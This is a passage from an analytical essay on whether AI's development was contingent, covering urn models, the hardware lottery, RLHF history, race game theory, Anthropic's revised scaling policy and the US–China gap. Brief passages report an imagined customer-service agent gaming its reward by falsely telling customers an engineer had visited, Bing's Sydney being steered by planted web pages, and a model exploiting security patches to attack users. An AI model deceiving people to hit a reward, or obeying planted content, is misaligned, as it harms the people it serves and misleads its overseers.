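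The simplest model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, add another of the same colour, and repeat. If each ball stands for a user, every new user copies a random earlier one. The red share eventually settles at a random value. Before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

Early draws have the most influence. If the first three are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, so the red share is 80%. The expected final share is also 80%, because the expected share after each draw equals the share before it. If the urn has *r* red balls out of *n*, the next draw is red with probability *r*/*n*, which raises the share to (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Otherwise the share falls to *r*/(*n* + 1). The average of these two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is *r*/*n*.

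The first three balls drawn are the same colour in half of all urns, and in those urns the other colour ends up with a majority only one time in sixteen. By contrast, three red draws from an urn that already holds 500 balls of each colour raise the red share from 50% to 50.15%.

All this assumes that neither colour has an advantage. Suppose instead that each red ball is ten times as likely to be drawn as each blue one. Even if the first three draws are blue, so that the urn holds one red ball and four blue, the next draw is red with probability 10/14, or 71%. The red share still climbs towards 100%, and early luck affects only how long that takes. Red also comes to dominate eventually in this model with a slight advantage, but if each red ball is only 10% more likely to be drawn, red will typically take billions of draws to outnumber blue by ten to one.

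Arthur also studied stronger increasing returns, under which the worse option can win permanently. Suppose one technology starts out ten points better, and each user adds a point to the technology they pick. The worse one takes over if it ever leads by more than ten users. If it started ten thousand points behind, no plausible run of luck would give it a large enough lead.

Whether AI would have taken much the same course depends a good deal on how much better large neural networks were than the alternatives. If they were far better, it hardly matters who backed them early.

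### The hardware lottery

That advantage is hard to measure because researchers always compare methods on the machines they happen to have. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its other merits.

Hardware held neural networks back for decades. They need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, but ordinary processors worked through instructions one after another and fetched data from memory through a single narrow channel. Most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s ran logic programs, in which people wrote out knowledge as rules, because most AI researchers worked that way at the time. Hooker attributes the success of neural networks to a "hardware fluke", the discovery that graphics chips suited them, about forty years after the first paper on backpropagation.

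This history supports both sides. Neural networks took decades to prevail for reasons unrelated to their merits, which suggests that the timing could easily have been different. But they did prevail, on chips that gamers would have paid for anyway, and more than one team noticed that the chips were useful, so "fluke" seems a little strong.

Since then hardware has favoured neural networks. Chip designers now build for them, which makes other approaches expensive to try. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were designed to fix weaknesses in image recognition and ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also warns that hardware built for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing it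 word by word.

Researchers' attention works in a similar way. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a method that wins recognition attracts more follow-up work and tuning, which improve its results and bring it more recognition, much as in the urn. The lead transformers hold today therefore reflects years of investment in them, and nobody knows how much of that lead they would have had at the start.

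Researchers can have some influence over which chips are made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that do not exist yet, to create a market for those chips. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so a manufacturer will want to be fairly sure of that market first.

### How many people believed in scaling?

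Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those that look important only in retrospect, because few people work on them and one person leaving can set them back for years. Scaling up language models around 2018 fits this description quite well. A handful of people at OpenAI believed in it, while DeepMind was training agents in simulated worlds. Google had invented the transformer and owned plenty of chips, but it initially decided not to scale up language models aggressively.

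The beliefs of the people in charge can matter as much as luck in such cases. According to Bocconi University's summary of their work, Kazemi, Camuffo and Gambardella argue that economists explaining why industries get stuck on one path put too much weight on historical accidents and too little on decision-makers' theories about the future. Dario Amodei's belief in compute is plausibly such a theory.

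Potter is less worried about fragile discoveries because the overall rate of multiple invention on his list is high, even though the list includes inventions whose importance nobody saw at first. He admits that this is weak evidence, since he did not separate those inventions from the rest.

Without OpenAI, a delay of one to a few years seems plausible. Google had its own conversational language model, LaMDA, by early 2022, but everyone had seen GPT-3 by then, so LaMDA isn't evidence of what Google would have done alone. Still, Google had reason to make language models somewhat larger every year for translation and search, even without believing in AGI, and each improvement would have made the next one easier to justify. A delay of decades would require Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese companies all to have missed the same trend while the experiments kept getting cheaper.

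Separate communities do miss things for a long time, though. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians had limited contact and their work diverged. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years before he asked a Soviet colleague, and Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. AI researchers in the 2010s published almost everything, so nobody was isolated to this degree, but the example is a reason not to assume that clever people with the right tools always reach the same results.

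### Did RLHF make ChatGPT?

RLHF is a better test case because there are measurements. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) argues that his work on the technique between 2017 and 2020 sped AI up very little. He thinks supervised training would have done nearly as well, partly because he had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model that used only supervised training and a successor that used RLHF, and the differences were real but modest. He thinks ChatGPT took off because it was an assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when most people had not noticed how good the underlying models had become. As RLHF became more commercially valuable, other people would have had more reason to develop it.

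Richard Ngo's reply is based on InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how researchers hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Then they ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

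The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that lost to the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had received neither RLHF nor supervised training, so the smaller model's win could be due to either and doesn't test Christiano's claim. A more relevant comparison is with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the contractors' examples, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but much smaller than the headline result suggests. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt also helped the original GPT-3, which lost to the full-size InstructGPT 85% of the time without them and 71% with them.

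The experiment also partly answers Beth Barnes's objection that the small model had merely learned its own labellers' tastes. Ouyang and colleagues showed the answers to other contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labellers had. The objection still has some force because a few dozen contractors don't represent the general public.

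RLHF also took little compute. Training the largest InstructGPT model with it took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. Anyone with enough compute to train a model of that size could therefore add RLHF, which supports the case for overdetermination.

Yet having the means was not enough. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that no capabilities lab had set up RLHF independently of OpenAI, since Anthropic's founders came from there. Irving, who led DeepMind's Sparrow, had also come from OpenAI. The commenter also thought that RLHF's main commercial value lay in preventing embarrassing answers, which average ratings barely measure. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, turned hostile to its users in early 2023, the commenter took it as an example of how ChatGPT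 would behave without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly. It repeated itself, for instance, which older models without RLHF did not do. It could also search the web, so users could manipulate it by planting pages for it to find. The claim about its training was an outsider's guess, so Sydney is weak evidence either way.

The commenter also estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano replied that if people credited every event with an effect of that size, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later conceded that the arithmetic allows more effects of that size than he had suggested. For independent events, the variances add up rather than the effects themselves, so if investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred such events could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).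 Many decisions can therefore matter at once without any of them dominating.

Their estimates of the delay were surprisingly close. Christiano guessed that very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release, and the commenter guessed eight to sixteen. Both numbers are intuitions, but even the higher one is under four months, and it covers the whole product, not just RLHF. The commenter worried more about the number of companies that ChatGPT drew into the race, particularly Google and Microsoft.

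### A world without a safety movement

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a 2025 essay, imagines a much bigger change. In its alternative history, Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis or Sam Altman, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

In this alternative history, Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the research instead. Transformers still emerge from work on machine translation. In 2021 cloud companies begin to sell "Language Parroting Systems", somewhat weaker than GPT-3, as dull office infrastructure. Nobody trains them on human preferences, because that is expensive and customers can add a list of banned words. Models reach the compute of GPT-3.5 only in 2025, about three years later than they actually did.

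Progress then speeds up. Hobbyists discover that larger datasets and models work much better, the big companies copy them, and by 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on models that run on that year's chips. Nobody has prepared for what these systems might do. When a telephone company rewards its customer-service agent for closing complaints, the agent closes them by falsely telling people that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, and the industry buys more monitoring dashboards. By 2028 this world has started more slowly than the pessimistic forecasts of our own but has roughly caught up with them through a sharper acceleration.

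The essay uses its story to argue that removing the safety-minded founders would not have given safety more time. Its reasoning is that chips go on improving whether or not anyone trains large models on them, so a late start leaves an overhang of unused computing power and makes progress faster once training begins. Meanwhile, the ideas people need to recognise the danger would not have had ten years to develop.

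One critic thinks the real world would have changed much less. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy classes and films, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky introduced some founders to some investors, but many others were looking for similar opportunities. The critic guesses AI would be six months to a year behind, with different companies in front and less attention to alignment. The essay's defender replied that people who say this treat technology as predetermined, and that the rich world largely abandoned solar power for a couple of decades once the excitement faded. If Microsoft and Facebook had led AI, with the aims they had at the time, they might not have concentrated on language models at all.

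Another reader doubted that a single change would be enough to produce this world, and the story does seem to depend on another. In it, pressure from European regulators during the pandemic leads ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, to license its technology to others, which allows chip production to expand so fast in 2027. It isn't clear why the absence of people worried about AI would lead to that licensing, and without the licensing the final jump would be smaller.

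The essay is a story, as its closing section states, and provides no evidence that events would have gone this way. It understandably reuses the milestones of real AI history in much the same order. It is useful because it shows that "later" and "safer" are separate claims. One detail also supports Christiano's position. By 2026, companies in the quiet world have begun to train on human preferences anyway to reduce customer complaints, and they call it "variance control".

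### Which features could have come out differently?

Of the five features, whether anyone would build very capable AI seems to have depended least on particular decisions. The goal was well known, the components had several inventors, and the cost of trying kept falling. It seems that no single decision in the 2010s could have prevented it.

The date was more flexible, though perhaps less than the people involved think. Releasing ChatGPT may have moved the date by weeks or months, and the early bet on scaling may have moved it by a year or a few years.

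The broad technical route, neural networks running on parallel chips, was hard to avoid once video games had made the chips cheap. It is much less clear that the leading systems had to be text predictors turned into chatbots, because in 2018 one of the best-funded laboratories in the world was trying a different approach.

Individual decisions affected who built AI more than any other feature of its development. OpenAI had a few identifiable founders with an unusual motive, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Without these founders, Google would probably have led for longer, much as Western Union would have had the telephone without Alexander Graham Bell.

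Safety probably comes next, but the evidence is weakest here, and people disagree even about whether those decisions helped or hurt it. Without them, fewer companies might have raced, but fewer people inside those companies might have worried about the risks. Companies sell more when their assistants follow instructions, so someone would have worked on that part of alignment sooner or later. But methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check had no customers in 2018, and most of the people trying to develop them came from one small circle.

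## What keeps the present course in place?

Even if people could have taken AI in a different direction in 2015, they may not be able to now. Sam Altman could have dropped his plan for a rival to Google by not sending the email, but OpenAI now has investors, customers and thousands of employees who depend on it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, and that their choices then become fixed in equipment, investments and habits until "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes".

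How much the course of AI development can still change depends on why companies and governments keep to it. They do not want to fall behind their rivals, many of them believe that nobody can stop, and they have already spent and built a great deal.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its most famous model, the prisoner's dilemma, two players both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse, yet each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

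Suppose two countries are developing AI, and each can race or pause. With made-up payoffs, each gets 6 if both pause and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival pauses and 5 instead of 1 if the rival races. So both race and get 5, although both would have preferred the 6 they would have got by pausing together.

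This leaves out the danger that racing causes a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by *L*, whichever country caused it, and that its probability is 0.10 if one country races, 0.15 if both do, and zero if neither does. If the rival pauses, a country's expected payoff is 6 if it pauses and 10 − 0.10*L* if it races, so pausing is better if *L* exceeds 40. If the rival races, the expected payoff is 1 − 0.10*L* for pausing and 5 − 0.15*L* for racing, so pausing is better only if *L* exceeds 80.

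| Your payoff when | *L* = 0 | *L* = 20 | *L* = 60 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both pause | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| you race alone | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| you pause alone | 1 | −1 | −5 | −9 |
| both race | 5 | 2 | −4 | −10 |

Racing is the dominant strategy below 40, where the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and pausing is dominant above 80. Between 40 and 80, each country does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are then both stable, because neither country can gain by changing course alone.

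In that middle range, the better choice for a country depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. Pausing is better when that probability, *q*, is greater than 80/*L* − 1, which is about 33% at *L* = 60 and 60% at *L* = 50.

The result also depends on how much risk the second racer adds. In this example it adds five percentage points, so a country that drops out still faces most of the risk. If the second racer added nothing, racing would be the best reply to a racing rival however bad the catastrophe. If it doubled the risk from 10% to 20%, both thresholds would be 40 and the middle range would disappear. People who say "they'll build it anyway" usually assume that their own project adds little risk.

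Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future, argued in TIME in 2023 that AI differs from a classic arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint anyway and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. Grace also pointed out that the people racing have different incentives from everyone else, since most of us hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but their researchers and investors care a lot. A company could therefore find racing worthwhile at a level of danger that would make its own country want to stop.

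### When would a country choose to pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a more detailed model of these ideas to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

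In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. Safely winning is worth 1 and safely losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything if *W* is 1. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which lowers each country's payoff by *C*. A country that pauses and wins runs no such risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win. The size of this disadvantage depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A small advantage in speed nearly decides the race when σ is low, but as σ rises, luck matters more and racing helps less.

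If the two countries are level, their formulas reduce to two thresholds, where *B* = 0.15/σ:

- Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if *C* ≥ (*W*/0.30)(1 − *e*^(−*B*)) − 1.
- Pausing is the best reply to a racing rival if *C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.30)(*e*^*B* − 1) − 1.

With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both countries race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. In between, they would both pause if they trusted each other. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

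A large lead creates a different problem, because the frontrunner may pause while the laggard keeps racing, even when both understand the danger. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. Once *C* exceeds about 1.4, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it has a good chance of winning anyway. The laggard keeps racing against a paused frontrunner until *C* reaches about 3.6, because racing is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

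Anyone who seriously expects human extinction would put *C* far above the threshold of nine times the value of victory, while someone who thinks extinction is science fiction would put it near zero. The outcome therefore depends on what governments believe, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more afraid. They cite the 2023 open letters, polls in which most Americans wanted restrictions, and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up by 2024. Most of this is from before 2025, when an American administration opposed to "AI safety" took office, so it is little evidence of how the US government sees the danger now.

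The model may also make pausing look better than it is. A country that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe, which assumes that extra time solves the problem completely. The 15% comes from surveys of researchers about how likely AI is to go very badly, not about how much risk racing adds. The model has only two players, who choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect more players would leave less room for a pause. They have shown that a self-interested country could rationally pause, but whether any real country is in that position depends on numbers nobody has measured.

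### Is racing worth it?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the case for racing more directly. They at first accept most of what its supporters believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They also grant that a country's safety depends on who gets this advantage and that other countries are racing or soon will be.

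On this view, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because they think supporters of racing underestimate the danger. Even AI that obeys its owners could help a small group seize power, or frighten a rival into starting a war to prevent defeat. Political agreements and new laws take time, and faster AI research does little to speed them up.

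Racing also weakens the safety research that its supporters rely on. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind. And if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters reply that alignment researchers need powerful models both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. But even if a new model teaches researchers a lot, they may learn more from it in two years than in one.

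The second change lowers the payoff for a lone racer from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring a decisive advantage. A country might need to be many generations ahead. Rivals could catch up by stealing the model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, and only the top level would stop a determined state. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

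Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Under their new payoffs, a country gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. The two authors note in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival. If they had included this in the payoffs, mutual racing could have scored below 0, and holding back would then have been the best response even to a rival that races.

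The more important part of their argument is that a country can influence what its rival does. A country that races leads its rival to think it must race too, whereas threats, agreements and ways to check compliance can make racing less attractive. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no country is in that situation. In 2025 they did not think a true AGI race had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, talent still moved between countries, and companies were giving many strong models away.

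### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies face a version of the same game. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, removed that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

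The present course persists mainly because of a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview summarised by Slashdot that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

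In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that two of its earlier hopes had failed. It had expected other companies and governments to act once a model crossed a clear danger threshold, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. It had also hoped governments would help, but they had begun to put competitiveness first. Without that help, the strictest safeguards might be impossible. For example, RAND, an American research institute, thinks that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

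Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the company's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to take very expensive measures or pause.

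Williams and Freund initially disliked Anthropic's change of policy, but they came to prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed its new public risk reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have required enough sacrifice to show outsiders that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have pushed governments to act. If Anthropic instead reports that a risk is unacceptable but defends going ahead, that will not have the same effect. Other companies copied Anthropic's first policy and may copy the weaker one. If the problem really is collective action, Williams and Freund argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

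Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no company's safety promises are worth anything.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. In terms of the earlier example, Anthropic is offering to pause if the others do. If every company made the same offer, they could all pause together, or they could all keep racing while each waited for evidence about the others. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not oblige it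 to pause.

Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind has expressed similar doubts about whether one company can slow down without regulation. Antitrust law is another obstacle for companies that try to agree among themselves to slow down, as the lawsuit of September 2026 showed.

These companies have a financial interest in believing that stopping alone would do no good, which is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the belief false. The policy gives no evidence about how quickly competitors would fill the gap or how much safety research Anthropic would lose. It also doesn't estimate how much Anthropic's progress pushes the others to go faster, an extra danger that is assumed to be small in the simple game.

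### The China objection

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would not join it. In its strongest form, the argument is that Chinese companies are close behind and some openly want to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, who runs the technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. If American companies stopped for longer than their lead, a Chinese company would overtake them, and the first country to control superintelligence might gain power that nobody could ever take back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made this case in 2024, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

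A pause in the United States might not make anyone safer, because a superintelligence that escaped control in China would endanger Americans just as much. Those who had paused would also have given up their influence over how it was built. The United States cannot yet reliably check what happens in Chinese data centres, so it could pause under an agreement that China was secretly breaking. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which concluded that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

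The size of the American lead therefore matters, but people measure it in different ways. In June 2026 Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in performance, down from 9% in May, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had averaged 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, though China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to report good news. By contrast, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

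A percentage score on a set of tests doesn't measure how many months a rival needs to catch up. If a test is nearly too easy, two models can score almost the same and still differ a lot on harder work. The estimated gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models, which anyone can download, were four to six months behind the best private ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so estimates from public tests may make China look closer than it is. Most of these figures fit a lead of between a few months and the better part of a year.

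The number of Chinese companies strengthens the objection. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies against dozens in China that take turns leading. Stopping one or two of the Chinese companies would achieve little. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes how China's progress has increased the pressure on American companies and policymakers, as the game models would predict. In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries that are almost level are the most tempted to race.

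However, this objection applies only to the United States stopping alone for a long time. It doesn't show that both countries would refuse to slow down together, since each might fear the other's recklessness more than it wants to win.

The argument also assumes that China would keep up its speed without the Americans ahead of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because followers can distil the leader's models. If the leader slowed down, its followers would have less to copy. They would still have their own chips, money and talented researchers, so they would probably overtake the leader eventually, but it would take longer than the leader's current lead in months suggests.

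It is also unclear whether the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support for this claim in China's public statements or visible investments. A secret programme would leave few such traces, and Alibaba's plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence. But the Chinese government does not necessarily share Alibaba's goals, just as the US government does not necessarily share OpenAI's.

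### How expecting a race helps cause one

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote an influential paper for NASA on the coming of superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought superintelligence would be so valuable that competitors would stop at nothing to build it first. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) warns that if companies and governments believe AGI is certain to arrive, they will hurry to get it before anyone else. If AGI does become inevitable, the paper argues, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it.

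Fisher and Severini think this belief needs more support than it usually gets. People who hold it must assume that intelligence doesn't require biology, that very long historical trends are a guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Doubts about what AI can do are less convincing at the end of 2026 than when Fisher and Severini wrote, because AI systems now do research that only specialists could do before. But even if AGI is possible, it doesn't follow that everyone must race to build it.

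In the simple game, such a belief could fulfil itself at *L* = 60. Two countries that each see less than a one-in-three chance of the other pausing will both race, but the same countries would both pause if they were more optimistic. At *L* = 20, they would race whatever they expected. Belief can therefore cause a race only if the players are frightened enough to want a joint pause but not enough to pause alone. Nobody knows whether the United States and China are in that range.

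Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the inevitability of AI was one of three recurring themes. Twenty-one people testified over about fifteen hours, and Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Altman spoke as if OpenAI could either release powerful AI gradually or build it in secret and release it all at once, and he did not discuss the option of not building it.

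Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of the proposal to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. By then he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach argues that the assumption of inevitability led Blumenthal to set aside the proposal, which several expert witnesses had supported.

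Senator Blumenthal could have introduced a bill himself, so his prediction about whether Congress would act was also partly a statement about what he intended to do. But he may have been right about his colleagues. A study of what people said in hearings cannot show that lawmakers' belief in inevitability stopped them from legislating, because lobbying, partisanship or honest doubts about a pause could have had the same effect. It does show that some lawmakers repeated the industry's view of what was possible.

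Speakers at the hearings also connected inevitability to rivalry with China. Witnesses warned that strict rules would damage America's lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese AI that reinforced the values of the Communist Party. Once the government accepts this reasoning, China can treat its plans as evidence of American intentions. The White House's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and a Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that the United States was not about to pause.

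### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how large technical systems become harder to redirect as they grow. Society shapes a young system fairly easily. As the system matures, more equipment, specialists, companies and laws come to depend on it, and it increasingly shapes society. Hughes meant this as a middle position between technological determinism and constructivism.

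One of his examples is the German chemical company BASF, whose engineers learned in the early twentieth century to make ammonia at very high pressures. After the First World War they looked for new uses for their expensive plants and rare skills, and turned to making methanol and later petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap imported oil. By 1933 the company, which had become part of the giant IG Farben, needed a government that would guarantee its sales, and it made a deal with the Nazis. Nobody had planned this in 1913, but at each step the engineers and managers were looking for a way to use what they already had.

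AI companies are building up the same kind of weight, much faster. The data centres under construction in North America needed 2,688 megawatts of power at the end of 2022 and 5,341 a year later, according to research that Leach cites. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by September 2026 a single site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment running. The group's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold.

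Data centres and chips give their owners a strong reason to keep selling AI, but a weaker one to keep making it more capable. A data centre can earn money by running today's models for more customers, and its owner might even welcome a pause that stopped a competitor from making those models obsolete. Investors who paid for the promise of much more powerful systems would be less happy. Chips also age quickly, so companies have to keep deciding whether to buy new ones. If they lost confidence, or governments restricted the supply of chips, this momentum could fade within a few years.

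Any intervention is also hard to time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of their lives that changing it is slow and expensive.

Anthropic's attempt to measure biological risk is one example. Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that they are safe. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In Collingridge's account, the evidence eventually arrives, but by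 then it is hard to act on. With AI, the evidence may arrive after people have stopped using the model that was studied.

Collingridge's answer was to keep technologies flexible so that people could correct mistakes when they discovered them. Companies give up some of that flexibility whenever they release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They can't retrieve the downloaded copies the way they could withdraw a chatbot from their own servers. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, a gap it compares to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

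Open-weight models can already do serious harm. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw shortly before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had used such fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack people who had not yet updated. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, that could keep criminals from getting a better one, but they could go on using GLM 5.3.

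## Have societies held back other valuable technologies?

The forces that keep AI on its present course have also acted on other technologies. In 2019 Sam Altman told the New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible." Garrison Lovely notes in the newsletter Obsolete that Altman was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the father of the atomic bomb. If Altman were right, people would rarely leave a useful technology undeveloped.

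### Technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace thinks societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most possible machines are worthless, so nobody builds them. But she also lists valuable technologies that she guesses people have slowed drastically because of worries about safety or ethics, including fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

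Progress can also be slow when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody tried hard to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Penicillin is a poor guide to AI, though, because AI is not being neglected as penicillin was.

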